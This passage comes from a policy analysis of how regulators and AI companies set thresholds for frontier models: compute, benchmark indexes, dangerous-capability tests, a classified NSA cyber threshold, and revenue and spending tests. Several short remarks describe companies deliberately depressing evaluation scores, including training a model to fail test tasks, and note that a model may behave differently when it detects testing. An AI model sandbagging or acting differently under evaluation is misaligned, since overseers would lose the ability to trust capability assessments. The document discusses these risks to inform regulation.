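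Scores can also change after they are published. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.6 in an earlier copy of the table and 152.6 in September. The change did not affect its status in September, but from 18 November the threshold was the score of Gemini 3 Pro, which is 153.1 in the September data. Muse Spark would have exceeded that threshold with its old score but not with its new one.

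A regulator could handle close cases by requiring a clear margin, or by setting each model's status permanently on the day of release. The second option would also keep duties from lapsing while a company still sells the model. But the list of covered models would then only grow, which would remove part of the appeal of a relative rule.

### Designation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act uses benchmarks as evidence but sets no threshold score. Under Article 51, the European Commission can designate a model that was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

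Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, including how many tasks a model can do without extra training, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use. The Commission must also consider the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The remaining criteria concern the model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the Commission also looks at the number of registered end users.

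This lets the Commission designate a model like DeepSeek-V3, providing the second route that a compute filter needs. Officials can also disregard a benchmark that has become uninformative, which a fixed rule would not allow. But a developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can't predict from Annex XIII whether the Commission will designate it, because the annex assigns no weights to the criteria. Reach is also a strange indicator of whether a model is at the frontier, since a cheap and fairly weak model could have far more than 10,000 business customers.

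A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

### Saturated and faulty benchmarks

Any rule of this kind is only as reliable as its tests, and Epoch AI finds that general benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. At that point, the best models score too close to 100% for the test to rank them.

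Scores rose faster on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. A 50% threshold set in July 2025 would have covered no model at the time. Fourteen months later, the best score was so high that the benchmark could not have distinguished that model from a somewhat better one.

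Other benchmarks contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks drawn from real problems in open-source software. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, then writes a correction. One group of tests checks whether the problem is gone, and another checks whether everything else still works.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The best published score had recently risen from 74.9% to 80.9%. A model that solved every problem but failed each flawed test would score about 84%, so it could have missed a threshold of 85%. A model that had seen the official answers in training might still have passed,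 and OpenAI found that some frontier models had seen some of these answers.

Experts had missed these flaws. Epoch AI was earlier confident that the benchmark's error rate was relatively low, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now rates the benchmark "Flawed". Moving to a newer benchmark did not solve the problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used alternative, are broken.

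Although flawed tests in this benchmark understate how useful a model is to working programmers, a high score can also overstate it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that four maintainers of the software projects reviewed corrections that the automatic grader had passed, and would have rejected many of them. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects, so it cannot give a precise rate for the whole benchmark.

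### The effect of the harness

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and retries during a test. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

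Both scores are genuine. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so its score is better for a relative threshold. The higher score is closer to what a customer with good software can get out of the model, which matters more if the rule is about risk. A law that referred to "a score of 80% on ARC-AGI-3" without specifying the harness would leave it unclear whether GPT-6 Astra meets the threshold.

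Smaller choices have smaller but still significant effects. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch study in which one model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, varied between 74% and 80% depending on the settings. These included the wording of the prompt and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's answers are. Popular testing programs use different defaults for both. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. For comparison, OpenAI described a gain of six points on that benchmark over six months.

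### When scores arrive and who reports them

A developer can only run these tests once it has a model to test, which is too late to trigger duties that apply during training. The forecasts in METR's template reduce the delay, though they are less reliable than a compute budget.

An advantage of a 12-month rule over one based on the current leader is that developers know the target a year ahead, because the model to beat on any date is the best one that companies had deployed a year earlier. A lab planning a release for late June 2027 still has to guess its own model's score, but it already knows that it will count as a frontier developer if that model beats the best of June 2026, which in Epoch's data is Claude Fable 5, at 162.5.

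The starting date may be arguable, however. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page includes an announcement that the company had restored access to Claude Fable 5, and the Forum's definition does not specify whether an interruption restarts the 12 months.

Developers also publish many of the available scores themselves and can report only the favorable ones, which Epoch acknowledges could bias its index. Epoch also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other companies do. If so, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 may be further behind than their scores suggest.

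Companies benefit from high scores because customers and investors notice them. A legal threshold would give a company near the line a reason to want a low score. The company could test its model with a basic harness, give it little time to reason, or choose benchmarks it does badly on, all without falsifying a result. The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores gives an idea of how much a company could lower its score. Existing safeguards mostly guard against inflated scores, so a regulator could not assume they would work against deliberately low ones.

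### Combined, private and independent tests

Supporters of benchmark thresholds propose three main remedies: combining many benchmarks, keeping some questions private, and having someone other than the developer run the tests.

A combined index handles saturation well because harder benchmarks still separate models that have reached the top of an easier one, and new tests can be added without rebuilding the index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, uses the method to follow progress across several generations of models. An index also reduces the effect of any one faulty test, though it doesn't remove errors that many tests share.

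Writing an index into law is also difficult because Epoch may revisit the two models that anchor its scale. A statute that named a score of 150 could then change in meaning without a vote. A relative rule is safer, since it compares two models within the same edition of the index. Under either rule, a private organisation's technical decisions would affect which companies have legal duties. Epoch owns the index and runs it independently, but Google DeepMind funded the Rosetta Stone paper and some DeepMind researchers helped to write it. This is normal for research, but a regulator would probably want more distance from a company it regulates.

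Keeping benchmark questions private makes it harder to train a model on the answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, withholds the data for some of the tests in its main index and plans to increase the share. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its tasks and tests are public. If a company came under a law because of its score on a private test, it would have to trust whoever runs it. A regulator could let an independent reviewer inspect the questions in confidence.

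Independent testing is the best protection against selective reporting. Artificial Analysis runs every component benchmark itself before combining the results, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. Epoch runs some tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores even when they are unfavorable to the developer. Independent testing also settles which harness to use, because one tester can apply the same harness to every model.

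Thresholds that rely on outside testing can miss unreleased models, because outside testers generally see a model when customers do. Epoch's index also includes a model only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores are informative, meaning between 10% and 90%. Epoch's data include an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind that has no index score. To cover models that a lab uses only internally, a law would have to give the tester a right to examine them before release.

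None of these remedies helps with a model that is dangerous in one field and ordinary elsewhere. Epoch notes that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own domain. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits general capability into four scores, which show differences that a single number can hide. It finds that models have passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning, while human experts still lead on "fluid intelligence".

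Heron, the hypothetical model that is excellent at hacking but eighteen months behind on everything else, would fall outside the auditing paper's definition for this reason. Brundage and colleagues accept that their definition excludes such models, and they suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. Meeting any one of these would bring a model into scope.

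## Thresholds based on dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability in a hazardous field, such as cyberattack or biological weapons, that triggers extra safeguards. It would cover Heron, the hypothetical hacking model, because it measures the hazard itself. AI companies wrote such thresholds for their own models. The US government added one in June 2026 and has kept its criteria secret.

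### How a company's threshold works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set out the basic approach in 2024, which is to identify the level of ability at which a model poses a heightened risk unless its developer adds protection, check whether models have reached it, and plan the protection beforehand. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as those of Naver, G42 and Cohere, three companies that seldom appear on lists of frontier labs.

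A complete threshold has four parts. Larkfield, Heron's sixty-person developer, might fill them in for cyberattack like this:

| Part | What it settles | Larkfield's version |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who could do what harm with the model, and what stops them today | Criminals want to break into hospital networks but lack people who can find new software flaws |
| Test | Whether the model removes that obstacle | Heron attacks 50 programs, each with a serious flaw known only to the testers |
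| Threshold | How much ability is too much | Working attacks on 10 of the 50 |
| Required safeguard | What the company does at that level | Only vetted security firms may use Heron for hacking, and fewer employees can reach the weights |

The threat model matters most because the other parts follow from it. If Larkfield were worried about foreign intelligence services, which already employ skilled hackers, a model that finds ordinary flaws would add little danger, so the test would need much harder targets.

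The threshold is the least scientific part, because Larkfield has to judge how much help would make a real difference to a criminal group. The test doesn't show that ten successes are dangerous and nine are safe. Larkfield would be wise to set the number low in case its judgement is wrong.

METR sorts the safeguards into security for the model weights and limits on who can use the model or what it will do. These need their own tests, since a model can be capable of something and still refuse to do it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports how often attempts to trick a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons succeed. In November 2026, it listed success rates of 5.7% (chemical) and 6.2% (biological) for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% (chemical) for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates are for a single attempt, and an attacker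 can usually make many.

### OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's CB-1

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes an existing bottleneck to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, given tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, because someone could steal it or it could do damage inside the company.

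OpenAI first treated a launch as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, and described the classification as a precaution. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. Even the top level therefore did not prevent a release. A company's threshold determines which safeguards a model needs, and the company then decides whether they are good enough.

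Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns help with novel ones. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

CB-1 and CB-2 need different tests. For CB-1, testers can check a model's advice against established science and see whether people with modest training do better with the model than without it. CB-2 concerns weapons that nobody has made, so testers have no established answers to check against and must rely much more on the opinion of experts who have worked with the model. A finding that a model has not reached CB-2 is therefore less certain than a finding that it has reached CB-1, even though the CB-2 finding determines whether Anthropic can forgo the heavier safeguards.

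Outsiders can't easily compare these published thresholds. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 are based on different threat models, and each company decides for itself when a model has reached its level.

### Companies that set numbers

A few companies have reduced the judgement involved by setting numerical thresholds. In its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy, Magic, a startup that builds coding models, set a threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. If a model scored higher, Magic would adopt a full system of dangerous-capability tests before developing the model much further or releasing it. LiveCodeBench does not measure danger, so Magic was using an easy general test to decide when to start specific tests that take more work. Many models have since scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench.

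Under the August 2025 version of xAI's Risk Management Framework, a model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. An outsider with the same list of queries could check this, which is an advantage over a threshold described only in words. But the number measures refusals rather than capabilities. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but nearly always refused would pass, yet it would be extremely dangerous if someone stole its weights and trained the refusals away.

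A numerical threshold is useful only to the extent that its test reflects the threat model. Larkfield's threshold of ten out of fifty is informative because the fifty programs resemble the ones that hospitals use. Programming exercises would be more convenient to test, but the results would reveal less about the threat to hospital networks.

### The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* presents it as a response to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that April. An early draft would have made government vetting mandatory, and another would have given the government 90 days with each model.

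The signed order is much milder. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things. One is a classified benchmarking process that assesses the cyber capabilities of AI models and determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The other is a voluntary framework with three steps for developers:

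1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, which comes before any public release. Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

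The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Grammatically, the phrase seems to refer to setting the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the director's role as both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, and objects that this leaves nobody with the relevant expertise to catch errors.

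"Covered frontier model" is a narrower category than its name suggests, because the order mentions only cyber capabilities. Even the world's best model at designing pathogens could fall outside the category. The order gives no compute figure and does not require a model to be near the general frontier. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model", and says the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

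### What is known since August

The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

An August column in Semafor reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to release the details. The column also cited a Politico report that the vetting would apply only to the top models of US developers and would exempt cheaper AI software.

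The White House told leading developers in August that the testing programme would also exclude open-weight models, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). This is a large exception for a scheme about hacking, because developers cannot recall these models. Hospitals and banks would arguably benefit more from a month's warning about an open-weight model than about one that its developer can switch off.

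The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland on 27 August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Kosiba did not name the participating companies. He also did not confirm that any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model, or that the arrangement was fully running. As of early December 2026, neither the government nor any developer appears to have publicly named a model that the NSA has designated.

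The NSA may still have designated some. Both the test and the framework are secret, so a designation could easily be secret too.

It is also unclear how voluntary the scheme is in practice. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks companies probably cooperate because resisting would leave them worse off. In the weeks after the order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved organisations for two weeks, and an export-control order took Anthropic's frontier models offline for nineteen days. After seeing this, a company might well hesitate to decline an invitation from the NSA.

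On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would remove the ambiguity by making review compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons and cyber threats. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

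### Should the criteria be secret?

Secrecy has obvious advantages when the test is about hacking. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticizes the order but grants that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. A good cyber test also contains realistic targets and working attacks on them. Publishing it would let criminals practice on the targets and use the attacks against any flaw that nobody has fixed.

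A public test also loses its value as a measurement, because developers can train for it. A company that wanted to avoid designation could train its model to fail the test's tasks while leaving its other hacking skills intact. It could not do this nearly as precisely for a test it had never seen.

The Semafor column gives a more political defence. It argues that the science of AI safety is too immature for the government to certify anything as safe, and that the real purpose is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This plausibly describes what the NSA wants, but it is a poor argument for using the result to sort models, because an agency could get its head start without designating any models.

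Secrecy harms developers first. Larkfield cannot tell from any published rule whether Heron is a covered frontier model. It can ask, as the order allows, but it would have to show an intelligence agency an unfinished product to find out. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review the model, and a classified threshold makes that impossible for anyone who has not been through the process. OpenAI and Anthropic, which discussed the framework with the White House, presumably have a much better idea of the threshold than a new company.

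The order calls for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Hickok points out that even participating developers may not learn the results for their own models if they lack security clearances, and that academics and journalists cannot find out how consistently the NSA applies its threshold. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress.

Officials could also get the test wrong, and, as with private benchmarks, few outsiders could find the mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, act as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Using them would also help address Gottheimer's complaint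 that outside testers lack the clearances and capacity to replace a government review.

### A public screen with classified tests

De Mooy proposes a compromise that borrows from export controls. For decades, the US government has published the technical limits above which encryption or computer hardware needs a licence, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests doing the same for AI. The government would publish a screening threshold, based on compute or capability, and update it as the technology changes. A developer above the threshold would know to expect a review, but the tests used in it would be secret.

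For Larkfield, this would replace an unanswerable question with an easy one, and nearly all universities could rule themselves out at once.

The screen then determines which models reach the classified test. If the government screened models using the American compute figure of 10^26 operations, Heron would never reach that test. De Mooy acknowledges this weakness and would add tests of dangerous capabilities and checks for important changes after training. A screen based on a public hacking benchmark would catch Heron, but a developer could train against the benchmark.

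Export controls also show how companies respond to a published limit. In 2022, the US restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed cut from 600 to 400. The government tightened the rule a year later.

A low screen would reduce this problem, because a company would have to give up a lot of useful ability to stay below it. The government would need enough staff to test every model above the screen within 30 days.

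Some details of the tests can be public too. Gray Swan publishes its methods and results for each model but keeps the individual test items private. A government could do the same by announcing which kinds of attack it tests for and how many models have crossed the threshold, without releasing the exploits. De Mooy similarly asks for the categories of capability and the standard of evidence in unclassified form, plus yearly statistics on reviews and their outcomes. But she notes that, days after Trump signed the order, his administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian AI testing body, to stop publishing its assessments.

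On balance, there is a strong case for classifying the test items but a weak one for classifying the existence and outcome of a review. An attacker learns little from knowing that a model is covered, especially since companies often reveal as much in their own announcements, as OpenAI did when it publicly said that GPT-6 Astra was at its Critical level.

### A shared hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal that names no author, would replace the companies' separate thresholds with a single published scale. It argues that AI has "no common measuring stick". Nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, whereas AI developers write their own rules with virtually no oversight.

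The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the levels with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, along with the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners working inside the most advanced AI companies would then check that each model's safeguards match its level.

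Such a scale would make OpenAI's and Anthropic's findings comparable. It would also take the choice of threshold away from the company that has to pay for the safeguards. At least one company seems willing to give up that choice. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 30 November for mandatory safety thresholds and government power to block unsafe models.

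The proposal draws on the Department of Energy's nuclear categories and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The nuclear comparison is weaker, because those categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a site holds, and AI has no comparable measurable quantity. Biosafety levels are closer, since experts assign them by judging how a pathogen spreads, how severe the disease is and what work a laboratory will do with it. But an AI model can become more dangerous when someone connects it to better tools, while a stored pathogen keeps roughly the same properties from year to year.

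The framework also leaves the hardest questions to the agencies. It does not specify the number of levels, describe any of them, or explain how to treat a model that ranks high for cyberattack and low for biological weapons. Six months is a short time to settle these questions, given that companies have been revising their own thresholds for years.

### What a test can miss

Whether a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to get its best performance. Suppose that Heron has a 5% chance of breaking into any one of Larkfield's fifty programs on a single attempt. If the testers give it one try at each, it will break into two or three on average, well below the threshold of ten. If they give it ten tries at each, and the attempts are independent, the same model will have about a 40% chance per program and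 will break into about twenty on average.

Larkfield would have to decide how many attempts a real criminal would pay for. It also cannot test with tools that do not exist yet, although its customers may be using them a year after release. A test can therefore prove that a model can do something dangerous, but if the model fails the test, that is only limited evidence that it cannot. A company therefore has good reason to assume that a model has crossed a threshold when the evidence is unclear, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. The executive order's 30-day limit also looks tight, since the NSA would have to learn how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model in that time.

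A model may also behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it.

Testing one model at a time can also miss what models can do together. De Mooy argues that the important capabilities increasingly come from systems of interacting models. A thousand copies of Heron that divide up the work and share what they find might break into programs that a single copy cannot.

Narrow models can be dangerous without general ability, but a threshold catches them only if someone applies it to them. Company policies apply only to the models of the companies that wrote them, and the government's scheme relies on developers to come forward. If Politico's account is correct, the government is not examining models below the top American ones. Regulators can't run classified hacking tests and biology trials on every model in the world, so they need an easily checked sign that a small or specialised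 model deserves attention. Training data is one candidate, and METR's template for companies behind the frontier already uses it.

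## Company size tests and exemptions for startups and universities

Compute, benchmark and capability thresholds classify a model. American legislators usually add a revenue or spending threshold for the company that built it, and reserve the heavier duties for companies above that threshold.

One reason to use a revenue threshold alongside a compute threshold is that compute keeps getting cheaper. A training run of 10^26 operations cost around $100 million in 2024. If the price halved every two years, the same run would cost $25 million in 2028 and about $6 million in 2032, which many startups could afford. A revenue threshold would still separate those startups from the largest companies.

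The other reason is that much of the cost of compliance is about the same whatever the company's size. Suppose writing a safety policy, testing models against it and reporting the results costs $3 million a year. That would be 7.5% of Larkfield's $40 million in annual revenue, but only 0.03% for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

California settled on its revenue threshold late. Legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million and split developers into two tiers to meet opponents' concerns, according to a September 2025 analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold, and a "large frontier developer" also exceeds the revenue threshold. The committee reasoned that better-resourced companies should disclose more, while everyone above the compute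 threshold should meet some basic requirements.

### The case for regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would go further. They think a law should apply to a developer because of what kind of company it is, and that its duties should extend to everything risky the company does. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published their paper in July 2025. (Dean Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.)

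They begin with the weaknesses of compute thresholds, including two problems that will matter more if AI keeps improving. First, some future models may keep learning after release. If a law counted that learning as training, heavy use alone could push a model over the threshold, but if the law ignored it, the compute total would leave out part of what made the model capable. Second, developers are trying to automate AI research. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a much more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the second model inherits the first one's status, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work.

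In their view, a dangerous-capability threshold has a different flaw. It discourages developers from looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. This would be especially harmful now, since the public relies on these companies for much of what it knows about the risks.

Their main argument is that much of the danger does not come from any one model. A company can let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent both. None of this changes a model's compute or test scores. The danger can also come from a combination of models, as when a developer has a very capable autonomous agent that lacks non-public knowledge about creating biological threats and a much weaker model that has it.

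Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so American law regulates many financial firms as firms. A manufacturer usually can't make a drug more dangerous after it has left the factory, so it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time. A deployed AI model is more like the financial product, because its safety depends on the developer continuing to monitor it and defend it against newly discovered attacks.

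The paper's sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. Including planned spending would bring in a new lab with a large budget before it had finished its first model.

This approach also avoids having to define a "new" model. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, so somebody has to decide which changes are substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on whatever it is training, storing or deploying, and report major decisions in between.

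The billion-dollar figure is simple, but it would be harder to decide what counts towards it. The sample clause counts only work aimed at broad abilities comparable to or beyond typical human thinking, and a robotics company might reasonably disagree with a regulator about whether its research qualifies. A company that uses the same chips to train models and to serve customers would have to divide the cost between the two uses. The proposal therefore replaces some arguments about engineering with arguments about accounting, which regulators have more practice in settling.

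The paper leaves room for model thresholds in a mixed design, which it describes as a possible step towards its own proposal. In this design, a model threshold decides which companies are covered, and the duties then extend to the whole company. California's SB 53, which the legislature passed two months later, comes fairly close to this. It starts with a compute threshold, but it requires large developers to explain their internal governance and how they manage the risks of using their own models.

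### Evasion and dangerous small developers

A company could try to escape a spending test by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, each below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with similar evasion before. Labour law can treat nominally separate firms as one employer, and banking regulators look at who really controls a company. They expect these methods to work even better for AI, because few companies can claim to be at the frontier and an attempt at evasion would stand out.

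That argument is convincing for a company that splits itself up, but less so for a lab that a large company funds without controlling, since the two may have ordinary commercial reasons for the arrangement.

A more serious problem is that a company test misses dangerous models from small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the largest developers might not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons. They argue that it would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would have their own risks that somebody needs to study. They say they have no very good answer for the models behind the frontier, although they support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

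Bommasani and colleagues had warned against general company-level thresholds three weeks earlier, in the California report. They argued that small organisations can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek had shown, and that a company-wide figure can bring in huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A test of AI spending would exclude most of those firms, because an oil company with $100 billion in revenue may spend very little on AI, but it could still miss small organisations that build risky models.

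### The tests compared

All the laws and bills in this table also require a model to exceed 10^26 operations.

| Law or bill | Money test | Period |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | The model cost more than $100 million to train | None; applies to each model |
| California's SB 53, "large" | Revenue above $500 million | Previous calendar year |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended, "large" | Revenue above $500 million | Previous calendar year |
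| Illinois SB 315 as the Senate passed it, "large" | Revenue above $500 million | Previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Previous 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Previous 36 months |

SB 1047's dollar threshold applied to spending on a single model, so it would have covered a company of any size that spent enough. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, legislators added it because critics expected falling prices to bring more and more ordinary models over the compute threshold.

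New York originally used a spending test too. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended act replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

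The amendment made compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states, but New York's definition of a large developer no longer covers a lab that spends heavily for years before selling anything. The final definition of a frontier model in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also has no separate clause for distillation.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), as passed by the Senate, uses the same revenue figure. All three states add the revenue of affiliates to the developer's own, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it.

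The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, is harder to compare because it totals revenue and spending over three years. Its lower revenue figure averages about $17 million a year, far below the states' $500 million. The bill excludes small companies mainly through its spending condition of $1 billion over three years, an average of $333 million a year. It counts a company's spending on AI development, training, modification, security and evaluation, however its accountants classify it. This condition is broader than Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause because it is not limited to general-purpose models.

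The period also affects how soon a fast-growing company moves into the upper tier. Suppose a lab sells nothing in 2026 and then earns $100 million a month from January 2027. California would not treat it as large until January 2028, because its test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act applies its test to the total on the first day of every month. If the Act were already law and the lab had spent $1 billion, the lab would become large on 1 February 2027. The monthly test is better because a lab can release several generations of models in a year.

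### Exemptions for universities and small firms

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power to New York research institutions. A university that trained a model for research and then sold access to it could probably not rely on the exemption for the commercial activity. A university in Boston that offered a frontier model to users in New York would not qualify either, because the exemption covers only institutions in New York.

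California has no such exemption, as Gluck and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* point out. This makes little difference at present because, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, academic institutions lack the computing power to do research on the scale of large developers.

It could matter later, partly because SB 53 also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and calls for reasonable efforts to place it within the University of California. If the state built a large enough cluster, a university could cross the compute threshold. It might then count as a *large* frontier developer, because big research universities often take in well over $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. The revenue test, which was meant to spare organisations with few resources,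 would then put a university in the same tier as Google.

The wording of the New York and Illinois texts may also help some public universities. Both texts apply to a "person", and their definitions of that term end with a catch-all for other "nongovernmental" organisations. A state university, unlike a private one, could argue that it is part of the government and falls outside the definition.

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A university can therefore train and study a large model without coming under the Act, regardless of its location or revenue. The exemption is less certain if the university publishes the weights and companies build products on them, because research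 may no longer be the model's sole purpose.

One of the Act's explanatory recitals calls for simplified ways for small and medium-sized companies, including startups, to meet the duties for general-purpose models. But the Act does not exempt small firms, and a company whose model has systemic risk must meet those duties however low its revenue. Larkfield's model Heron is above the European compute threshold and below the American one, so the company would have more to do in Europe than in California, where it would not need a size exemption.

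### Five cases

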